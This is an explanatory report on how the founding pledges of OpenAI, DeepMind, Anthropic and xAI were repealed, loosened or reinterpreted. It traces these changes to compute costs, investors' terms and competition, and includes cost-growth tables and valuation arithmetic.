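# Why founding commitments of AI labs erode under capital needs and competition

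## What AI labs pledged at their founding and what they did later

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn from it. In October 2025 it converted that arm into a company with no cap on investors' returns, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a minority of the shares.

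Several other leading AI companies made founding commitments and later dropped, loosened or reinterpreted them. A founding commitment is a public or legal promise about purpose, structure or conduct that a lab made at or near its start, or later presented as part of its identity. The definition includes later promises because some of the best-known ones came years after the founding. Critics often call such changes mission drift, meaning an organization's gradual move from its stated purpose toward other aims, usually commercial ones. The term applies whatever the cause, which could be money, rivals, new owners or an honest change of mind. The cause affects how much anyone should rely on the next promise.

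Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it in more economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Compute is the chips and running time needed to train and run AI models. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, which takes a lot of compute and therefore a lot of money.

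### The four labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build general intelligence and then apply it to other problems. They sold the company to Google in January 2014. According to TIME, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise as part of the sale that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. The lab had considerable independence for years. A bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

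OpenAI's first co-chairs were the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, they founded it in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis could. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and promised to share any patents with the world.

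Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and now has more than 5,000 employees.

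Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, a for-profit AI company, in 2023. He has long said that AI could kill everyone, and he repeated this in court in 2026 while arguing that OpenAI's leaders should not be trusted with a for-profit AI company.

The founders of three of these labs distrusted an earlier lab, so they had a reason to advertise the promises that set their own apart.

### Legal forms

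A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus to investors, so it has no shares to sell. Its money comes from donations, grants and its own earnings.

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a hybrid structure that it called a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for the first round. Someone who invested $10 million could take out as much as $1 billion, so the cap would limit returns only if the company became enormously valuable. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and by 2021 Altman described the figure as in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where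 investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It can sell shares freely, and its legal form doesn't limit what shareholders earn. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Nevada, where Musk registered xAI, has its own version, the benefit corporation. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

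Anthropic also gave a trust the power to elect directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, and they mostly want returns. Anthropic created a special class of stock and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The stock lets the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three, as lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

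### The pledges and the later conduct

| Lab | Year | Pledge in brief | Later conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 2014 | Its technology will never serve military or surveillance purposes | Google's cloud business sold it to militaries by 2024 |
| DeepMind | 2014 | An ethics board will oversee how Google uses the technology | The board met once |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit, with no need to earn a return | Created a for-profit arm in 2019; made it a PBC in 2025 |
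| OpenAI | 2015 | Researchers publish; patents go to the world | Forecast less publishing in 2018; at first held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 |
| Google | 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted the wording in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first | Left it out of new principles in April 2026 |
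| OpenAI | 2019 | Investors' returns have a cap | Abolished the cap in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped the general pledge in February 2026 |
| xAI | 2023 | Benefit corporation with a duty to society | Gave up the status in May 2024 |

### Four kinds of departure

For some entries in the right-hand column, the lab repealed its pledge. For others, it loosened the pledge's conditions, reinterpreted its wording, or never carried it out and said nothing about it.

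In a repeal, the lab deletes the promise. Anthropic has argued for its repeal more openly than other labs have. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which deals with catastrophic risks, originally stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make such a case and it has not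 matched them. Anthropic (2026) also published its own assessment of which parts of the old policy had worked.

Google also gave a reason for its repeal. In 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Fortune (2025) reported that Google had removed this wording from its AI principles. In a blog post defending the change, Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as Computer Weekly reported. xAI seems to have given no explanation. It ended its benefit-corporation status through a filing with Nevada's secretary of state while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding aims. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* appeared only the following year.

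Loosened conditions are harder to spot, because the promise itself remains in the text. They usually take the form of an escape clause, which lets a pledge's maker suspend or change it under stated conditions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic's clause grew. In 2023 the company could relax its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a far more ordinary event. Anthropic's changelog for that version describes the company as "maintaining our commitment" and lists the most notable changes at some length, but omits the wider escape clause. The pause pledge had therefore lost much of its force sixteen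 months before the repeal that made the news. OpenAI similarly loosened its profit cap before abolishing it, by changing the rules so that the cap would rise over time.

In a reinterpretation, a lab keeps the words of its pledge but changes their meaning. When OpenAI announced its 2025 restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*, it wrote, "Today, OpenAI remains a nonprofit". In 2015 that sentence would have described the whole organization. But in 2019 OpenAI announced that "OpenAI" would from then on refer to the for-profit company, which employed most of the staff. By that convention the 2025 sentence is false, because only the Foundation is a nonprofit.

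The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's equity but has more control than that share suggests. It kept its power over the company's board and, under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a veto on new model releases, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, an article from The Fletcher School, therefore goes too far in taking the 26% stake to mean that the nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. OpenAI can fairly claim that the Foundation still sits at the top of its structure, but it has a much weaker claim to be free of the need to earn a return.

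Google DeepMind's 2014 promise covered what anyone would do with the lab's technology. When nearly 200 employees protested against military contracts in 2024, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of service. The promise had narrowed to what one division builds. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted afterwards the AI principles "haven't changed". Turner had fought the deal as an employee, so this is one side's account, and Hassabis may have meant the 2025 version of the principles, which had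 already dropped the weapons pledge.

Broken commitments are hardest to trace when a lab abandons them without saying so. The clearest case is the ethics board that DeepMind's founders wanted as part of the sale to Google. The Guardian asked several times who sat on the board and whether it had met. It got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". TIME later reported that the board met only once and that Google's general AI principles soon replaced it. Google did not publicize the board's end.

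OpenAI's promise to stop competing probably belongs here too, though the case is less clear. The Charter committed the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The typical condition was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As late as 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause and the profit cap as the features that kept OpenAI's incentives in line with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no such promise, only an expectation that the company will sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the pledge, but Altman did not withdraw it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Whether OpenAI has broken the promise depends on whether any rival ever met the condition, which OpenAI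 itself judges.

The wording of old pledges needs checking against early copies. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the founding statement on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The company's formal mission statement has also become shorter. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared successive versions and found that the 2024 version is a single sentence that does not mention safety.

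### What the record can show about causes

The repeal of a pledge has a date, so researchers can check what happened just before it, such as a funding round, a rival's release, or a change of management. The lab often gives a reason too, but this deserves some suspicion because it is the lab's own account. Anthropic and Google both cited competition, the explanation that puts a lab in the best light.

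Loosening a commitment's conditions can reveal more than repealing it, because the changed clause shows which pressure the drafters expected to make the commitment hard to keep, before that pressure arrived. Anthropic's 2024 clause concerned other developers' conduct and did not mention money.

When a lab reinterprets a pledge instead of repealing it, that suggests it still gains something from appearing to keep its word. A lab that has sincerely come to think a pledge was mistaken can usually say so, as Anthropic did. But reinterpretation is only weak evidence against a sincere change of mind, because a lab may also avoid the word "repeal" on its lawyers' advice.

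When a lab quietly fails to keep a pledge, it gives no date or reason, and outsiders learn of the failure from leaks and persistent reporters. Any list of broken pledges is therefore likely to miss some of these cases and make labs that publish their changes look worse than labs that do not.

Six explanations could account for the labs' record on their founding pledges. More than one may be right about the same pledge, but each predicts something that the others do not.

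- Compute costs. Labs need more money than donors will give. If this is the cause, labs will give up the pledges that block fundraising before any outside investor has a claim on them, and will leave the other pledges alone.
- Investors' claims. People who have already put money in want it back with a profit. Departures should then come after the money arrives and follow the terms of the contracts, even at a lab with plenty of cash.
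- Loss of control. The people who made the promise no longer decide whether to keep it. They, or the boards they set up, should be on record objecting while someone else breaks it.
- Rivals. Keeping the promise means falling behind. A lab with a secure lead should keep its pledges and break them once it loses the lead, with its funding and management unchanged.
- Time inconsistency. The best plan when a lab makes a promise is no longer the best plan, for the same lab, when the promise falls due. The pledge should hold for as long as it costs nothing and fail at its trigger, although the same people are in charge and nothing has happened that they did not foresee.
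- Changed beliefs. The lab learned something. Revisions should then follow new evidence and run in both directions, so that some of them make the lab's life harder.

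## How compute costs pushed labs to outside capital

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with 55 staff, funded by donations, and over the next twenty months its leaders concluded that donations would never pay for what they wanted to build. No outside investor had a claim on OpenAI at that point, so its leaders' emails from the period are a good place to look for the effect of compute costs alone. The available emails are a biased selection, though, because OpenAI published some to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit and others surfaced as exhibits in the case.

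### The estimates of 2017

Sutskever made the technical argument in a June 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A lab with many chips can run many experiments side by side, or it can use all the chips on one big experiment and finish it sooner. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to big, fast experiments. But for years nobody had been able to spread a single experiment over many machines, so a rich lab could use its extra chips only to run more experiments of ordinary size. "For this reason, an academic lab could compete with Google," he wrote. By 2017 researchers could link hundreds of chips and run an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster that kept a lab competitive had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

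In July he explained why the size of the cluster limited results. AI breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of what they were doing if an experiment runs longer than that, and they build a bigger model if it finishes sooner. Since training time is roughly fixed, the hardware determines how large a model anyone can try. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

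He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He thought the equipment would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He also expected deep-learning hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years. Performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, by 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

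In November 2017, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in private notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the entry from the notes, which later became evidence about his candor with Musk. A wealthy foundation could have covered that amount. The $10 billion would have been harder to raise, but it was still a forecast in 2017.

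### What donors gave

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding in 2015, although Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, for a total of roughly $135 million, or about a seventh of the announced sum.

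OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much more they could raise in donations. Shivon Zilis, a go-between with Musk, summarized their views in a September 2017 message that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Zilis also reported that one potential donor disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though the donor had promised nothing. Musk thought that donors who saw a $10 billion target would "run to the hills".

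Altman said during the court case that OpenAI had aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, a third of Brockman's upper bound, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. This is the best evidence that donations fell short of OpenAI's actual needs as well as its forecasts, though it comes from a defendant in the case. Part of the shortfall arose because Musk had suspended his quarterly payments in 2017 during a quarrel over who would control the organization.

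In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth", though he may have been counting on money from the first investors, whom he had been courting since the spring. Three months later, OpenAI's leaders changed its structure because of what they expected the next few years to cost, though it still does not seem to have been close to running out of cash.

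### The capped-profit company

In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, but they dropped the plan after members of the safety team worried about the consequences and Musk opposed it. Brockman reported that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". By March Altman was designing an investment for four or five big corporations, with returns capped at fifty times what they put in. According to Zilis, the corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", which presumably meant they wanted to be close to the technology whether or not it ever made money.

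This plan became the capped-profit company of March 2019. Investors in the new company could make a fortune even under the cap, whereas donors get nothing back. A few days before the announcement, Altman sent Musk a draft that said "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit" and expressed a fear that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up the mission. OpenAI left both statements out of the published version, which said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance and that the organization had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". Both accounts are probably true, but only the draft makes the change sound forced, because it mentions the difficulty of raising money.

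Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times what the nonprofit has received from all its donors. Altman stressed that this was cash, not credit for Microsoft's Azure cloud service (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). But Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would spend much of its compute budget with its new investor. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) conceded that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but said this "would mean changing our focus". It would rather license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Google's researchers did not have to make this choice. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many corporate labs belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time.

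### Why donations could not keep up

If a training run costs $C$ today and the cost grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it costs

$$C \times g^t.$$

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that the total cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs would grow about 1,100-fold in eight years ($2.4^8$). A lab whose biggest run costs $5 million, about what Sutskever budgeted to operate his 5,000 GPUs for a year, would then need about $5.5 billion for its biggest run.

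The answer depends heavily on how fast costs grow. The same paper finds that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose only 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Training costs rose faster because training runs lasted longer and labs spent more on researchers. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than either earlier rate. This is roughly consistent with the compute in a frontier run growing fivefold a year while a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

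| Annual growth in cost | What the rate measures | A $5 million run after 4 years | After 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | Hardware of leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | $65 million | $850 million |
| 2.4-fold | Total training cost, earlier estimate | $166 million | $5.5 billion |
| 3.5-fold | Total training cost, November 2026 estimate | $750 million | $113 billion |

At the middle rate, a single run in the fourth year would cost more than OpenAI's nonprofit ever raised. By the eighth year, a run would cost more than the $4.6 billion a year being raised in 2019 by United Way, which calls itself the world's largest privately funded nonprofit. In October 2019, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably".

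The growth rate of compute costs was a bigger obstacle than any one year's bill. A wealthy donor could have paid for the 2018 budget, and perhaps the 2020 one. But to keep up, donors together would have had to more than double their giving every year, indefinitely, while their fortunes grew far more slowly. Investors can keep investing more because each new round raises the company's valuation, which makes earlier investments look successful and attracts more investors.

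OpenAI's actual spending has grown similarly. Brockman testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). That is 2.3-fold growth a year for nine years, though the recent totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training. To fund a year's compute through donations, OpenAI would now need about a twelfth of what Americans gave to charity in 2024, which was about $590 billion by the annual *Giving USA* count.

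Spending has not leveled off. In February, OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion through 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). OpenAI's spending is also on track to exceed its cash income by $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

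Anthropic started later and is growing faster. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its filing for a share sale listed $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. Training is only part of these totals. In late 2025, a single frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that cost could soon approach $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

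Customers now pay for much of the compute. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and its operating loss was small by comparison. In 2018, OpenAI had no such income and could not have earned it without becoming a different kind of organization.

### The influence of suppliers

Resource dependence theory offers a general explanation for why outside money would change how a lab behaves. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the organization theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that whoever supplies what an organization cannot do without gains influence over it. The influence grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the difficulty of finding it elsewhere. The supplier need not own shares or issue orders, because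 managers who know where next year's money has to come from will anticipate what the supplier wants.

OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft twice, and it accepted more conditions when it thought it needed more money. In September 2016, Microsoft offered $60 million worth of compute for $10 million if OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's tools and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days, Microsoft backed down and offered a deal for $50 million that required no promotion and let either side leave at any time. OpenAI could refuse the first terms because it wanted the compute but could manage without it. By 2019, it believed it needed billions of dollars, so it accepted an exclusive cloud provider and agreed to license its technology.

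The theory also implies that OpenAI was less independent in its nonprofit years than it may appear, because donors are suppliers too. By Musk's account in November 2017, he had provided 70% of the cash contributions. When he stopped paying, OpenAI was left with what Altman called "an extremely short runway of cash", and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had to step in to cover salaries. OpenAI did not need to earn a return, but it depended more on one person than most companies do on any single shareholder. Taking investors' money was partly a way to escape that dependence.

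Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have provided for Anthropic's data centers and chips. A special-purpose company borrows the money, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits as more of these chips go into use, will absorb much of the loss. This backing makes the borrowing much cheaper. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and wanted 8.5% on the part it does not, although the supported debt also gets repaid first. Google has similarly guaranteed some of the rent on Anthropic's data centers, and it also owns some of Anthropic's shares and competes with it.

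This is dependence on a large scale, but the loan terms don't show Google or Broadcom asking for influence over Anthropic's conduct. The same article presents the episode as good news for the labs because investors were so willing to lend, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. Having many willing lenders gives each one less power, on Pfeffer and Salancik's account, but suppliers of advanced chips are much harder to replace.

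### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic has also had to decide which investors to refuse. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. Dario Amodei had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. But in July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

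Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that taking money from the Middle East would probably enrich dictators. He was not happy about it, but he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025.

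In the memo, Amodei also comes close to stating resource dependence theory. He wanted a purely financial investment that gave the investors no control, and he still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf. But he expected the prospect of money in later rounds to give the investors some soft power and make it harder for Anthropic to refuse other requests. He proposed seeing how much the company could raise without conceding anything, and refusing if the investors asked for concessions.

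Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment is a weak example of a broken founding commitment, because the company seems never to have published a promise about Gulf investors, and an arm of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund was already the largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. The decision is stronger evidence about causes, since Amodei was explaining it to employees who shared his scruples and would have welcomed a better excuse. Yet he described going without Gulf money as harder, not impossible, so the money gave Anthropic more room for error in the race. Anthropic already had large investments from Google and Amazon, and within four months Microsoft and Nvidia had promised another $15 billion.

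### Was the capital necessary?

OpenAI's case for outside capital rests on a premise in its Charter, that "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is true, the need for outside capital follows fairly well from the growth rate of compute costs. Without that premise, the argument shows only that frontier labs need investors, not that OpenAI had to be a frontier lab.

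Much of what OpenAI promised in 2015 did not need billions. Researchers can publish on a small budget and study the safety of models that others have trained. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its language models along with the training data and code. In 2025 it received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to spend over five years, about what Brockman thought OpenAI might need for 2018 alone. Half of the money came from Nvidia, so even this lab depends partly on a chip supplier. But such a lab does not decide what the most capable systems will be like or when they appear, and OpenAI's founders wanted to. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing openly, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy its advances "for free"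 and apply them at scale. He also warned that investors in a for-profit OpenAI "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

Compute costs also don't explain most of the other broken pledges, because most of those pledges didn't hinder fundraising as OpenAI's nonprofit form did. Google could fund DeepMind from its own profits and still let the military promise lapse, and xAI could have remained a benefit corporation without limiting how many shares it sold.

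A lab's costs also depend on whether it tries to stay at the frontier. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, so repeating an experiment of the same size would cost about a third less annually at the current rate. After eight years, the $5 million run would cost around $200,000. Only frontier training gets more expensive, because the labs doing it keep spending more. Together, their spending sets the cost that each lab must meet to stay at the frontier.

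DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, seemed to break this pattern because it operated near the frontier for a time without outside investors. Its money came from a hedge fund that its founder also ran, which gave it the kind of wealthy patron OpenAI thought it had in Musk. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in chip time, for performance close to that of the best American models. The figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

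Such efficiency gains have not reduced what the leading labs spend. Amodei argued in an essay the following month that companies put the savings into training better models, because those are worth so much. He had a stake in the argument, but spending since then supports him. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are falling sharply but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

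Efficiency does make it cheaper to work slightly behind the frontier. On a measure of hacking ability, the best model with freely downloadable weights in October 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An organization that wanted to study near-frontier systems, and could accept being half a year behind, might download one and avoid most of the cost of training. It would depend on other companies continuing to build such models and release them for free.

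Governments could in principle have paid for frontier models, as they, rather than investors, did for the big particle accelerators in Sutskever's comparison, one of which cost several billion dollars. Public money has funded language models, including BLOOM in France in 2022 and Apertus in Switzerland in 2025, but neither matched the best commercial models of its day. In July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a three-step path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". In the emails made public since, he never returns to the third step, and nobody estimates its cost or asks which government might have paid for it.

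## How investors' money turns into revenue targets

The investors who paid for the labs' compute received shares, which people buy for the money they expect a company to make later. When a lab sells shares at a higher price than before, the new buyers are usually counting on more growth than earlier buyers needed. Managers turn that expectation into a revenue plan and use it to decide which products get engineers and chips. If the lab misses the plan, it will have trouble selling more shares.

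### From a share price to a sales target

Suppose investors value a lab at $1 trillion and want a return of 15% a year. If the lab pays no dividends, the whole return has to come from a rising share price. After five years the lab must be worth, in trillions of dollars,

$$1 \times 1.15^5 \approx 2.01.$$

Investors often compare a company's value with its annual revenue. Fast-growing companies sell for a high multiple of revenue, and the multiple tends to fall as growth slows. If the market values this lab at ten times revenue in five years, the lab will need about $200 billion in annual sales, roughly what Meta took in during 2025. In general, a company worth $V$ today, whose holders want a yearly return $r$ for $n$ years, needs annual revenue of

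$$R = \frac{V(1+r)^n}{m},$$

where $m$ is the multiple at the end.

| Change to the example | Value in five years | Annual sales needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.01 trillion | $201 billion |
| Investors want 10% a year | $1.61 trillion | $161 billion |
| Investors want 20% a year | $2.49 trillion | $249 billion |
| The final multiple is 5 | $2.01 trillion | $402 billion |
| The final multiple is 20 | $2.01 trillion | $101 billion |
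| The lab issues 3% more shares every year | $2.33 trillion | $233 billion |

The last row matters for AI labs because they pay their staff partly in new shares, so a lab's total value has to grow faster than the return on each share.

Anthropic is a real company of roughly this size. Nolan reported that its market value was about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 and had slipped toward $1 trillion by the end of the month. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. To reach $200 billion in five years, revenue would have to grow 24% a year, which looks modest for a company whose revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. On the same assumptions, someone who bought at the end of the first day needs revenue to reach about $350 billion, which would take 39% growth a year.

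The lab doesn't have to follow this arithmetic, and a falling share price doesn't take away the money it has already raised. The pressure comes from the next sale of shares, because a lab that spends more than it earns can't wait for a better price. If it raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, the existing owners give up just under 5% of the company. At a valuation of $500 billion, they give up about 9%.

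The multiple also raises the cost of a principled decision. At fifteen times revenue, giving up $1 billion of annual sales takes about $15 billion off the lab's market value if investors expect the loss to last. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is around $2 billion on nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, and a company that enforces its rules strictly has to explain the missing sales to shareholders.

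Revenue plans compete with other work most directly for chips. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team studying how to control AI smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never came close to giving it a fifth. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account supports the link between product plans and neglected safety work, but nobody has published figures showing where the chips went instead.

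### How investors ended OpenAI's profit cap

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's investors wrote the change they wanted into the terms of their funding.

By then OpenAI had loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment grows to about 620 times in a decade. In September 2024 Reuters reported that investors in OpenAI's next round would receive convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The notes would convert only if OpenAI restructured and removed the cap. The company raised $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $157 billion, and press reports said investors could ask for their money back if the restructuring took more than two years. In December OpenAI said that investors putting in this much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

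The next round had a tighter deadline. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The $21 billion gap was about as large as the sum SoftBank could withhold. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, which removed the cap on investors' profits.

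Altman gave a different reason in a May 2025 letter to staff. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but didn't in a world with many great AGI companies. This doesn't explain why investors cared about the cap. If competition was going to keep returns below it, the cap would have cost them nothing, and they could have left it in place. They evidently thought they might reach it. Fortune had reported in 2023 that Microsoft's profits from OpenAI would stop at $92 billion, and the restructuring gave Microsoft a stake valued at about $135 billion. The first figure is a limit on lifetime profits and the second is a price for all expected future profits, but that price makes little sense for an investor who could never collect more than $92 billion.

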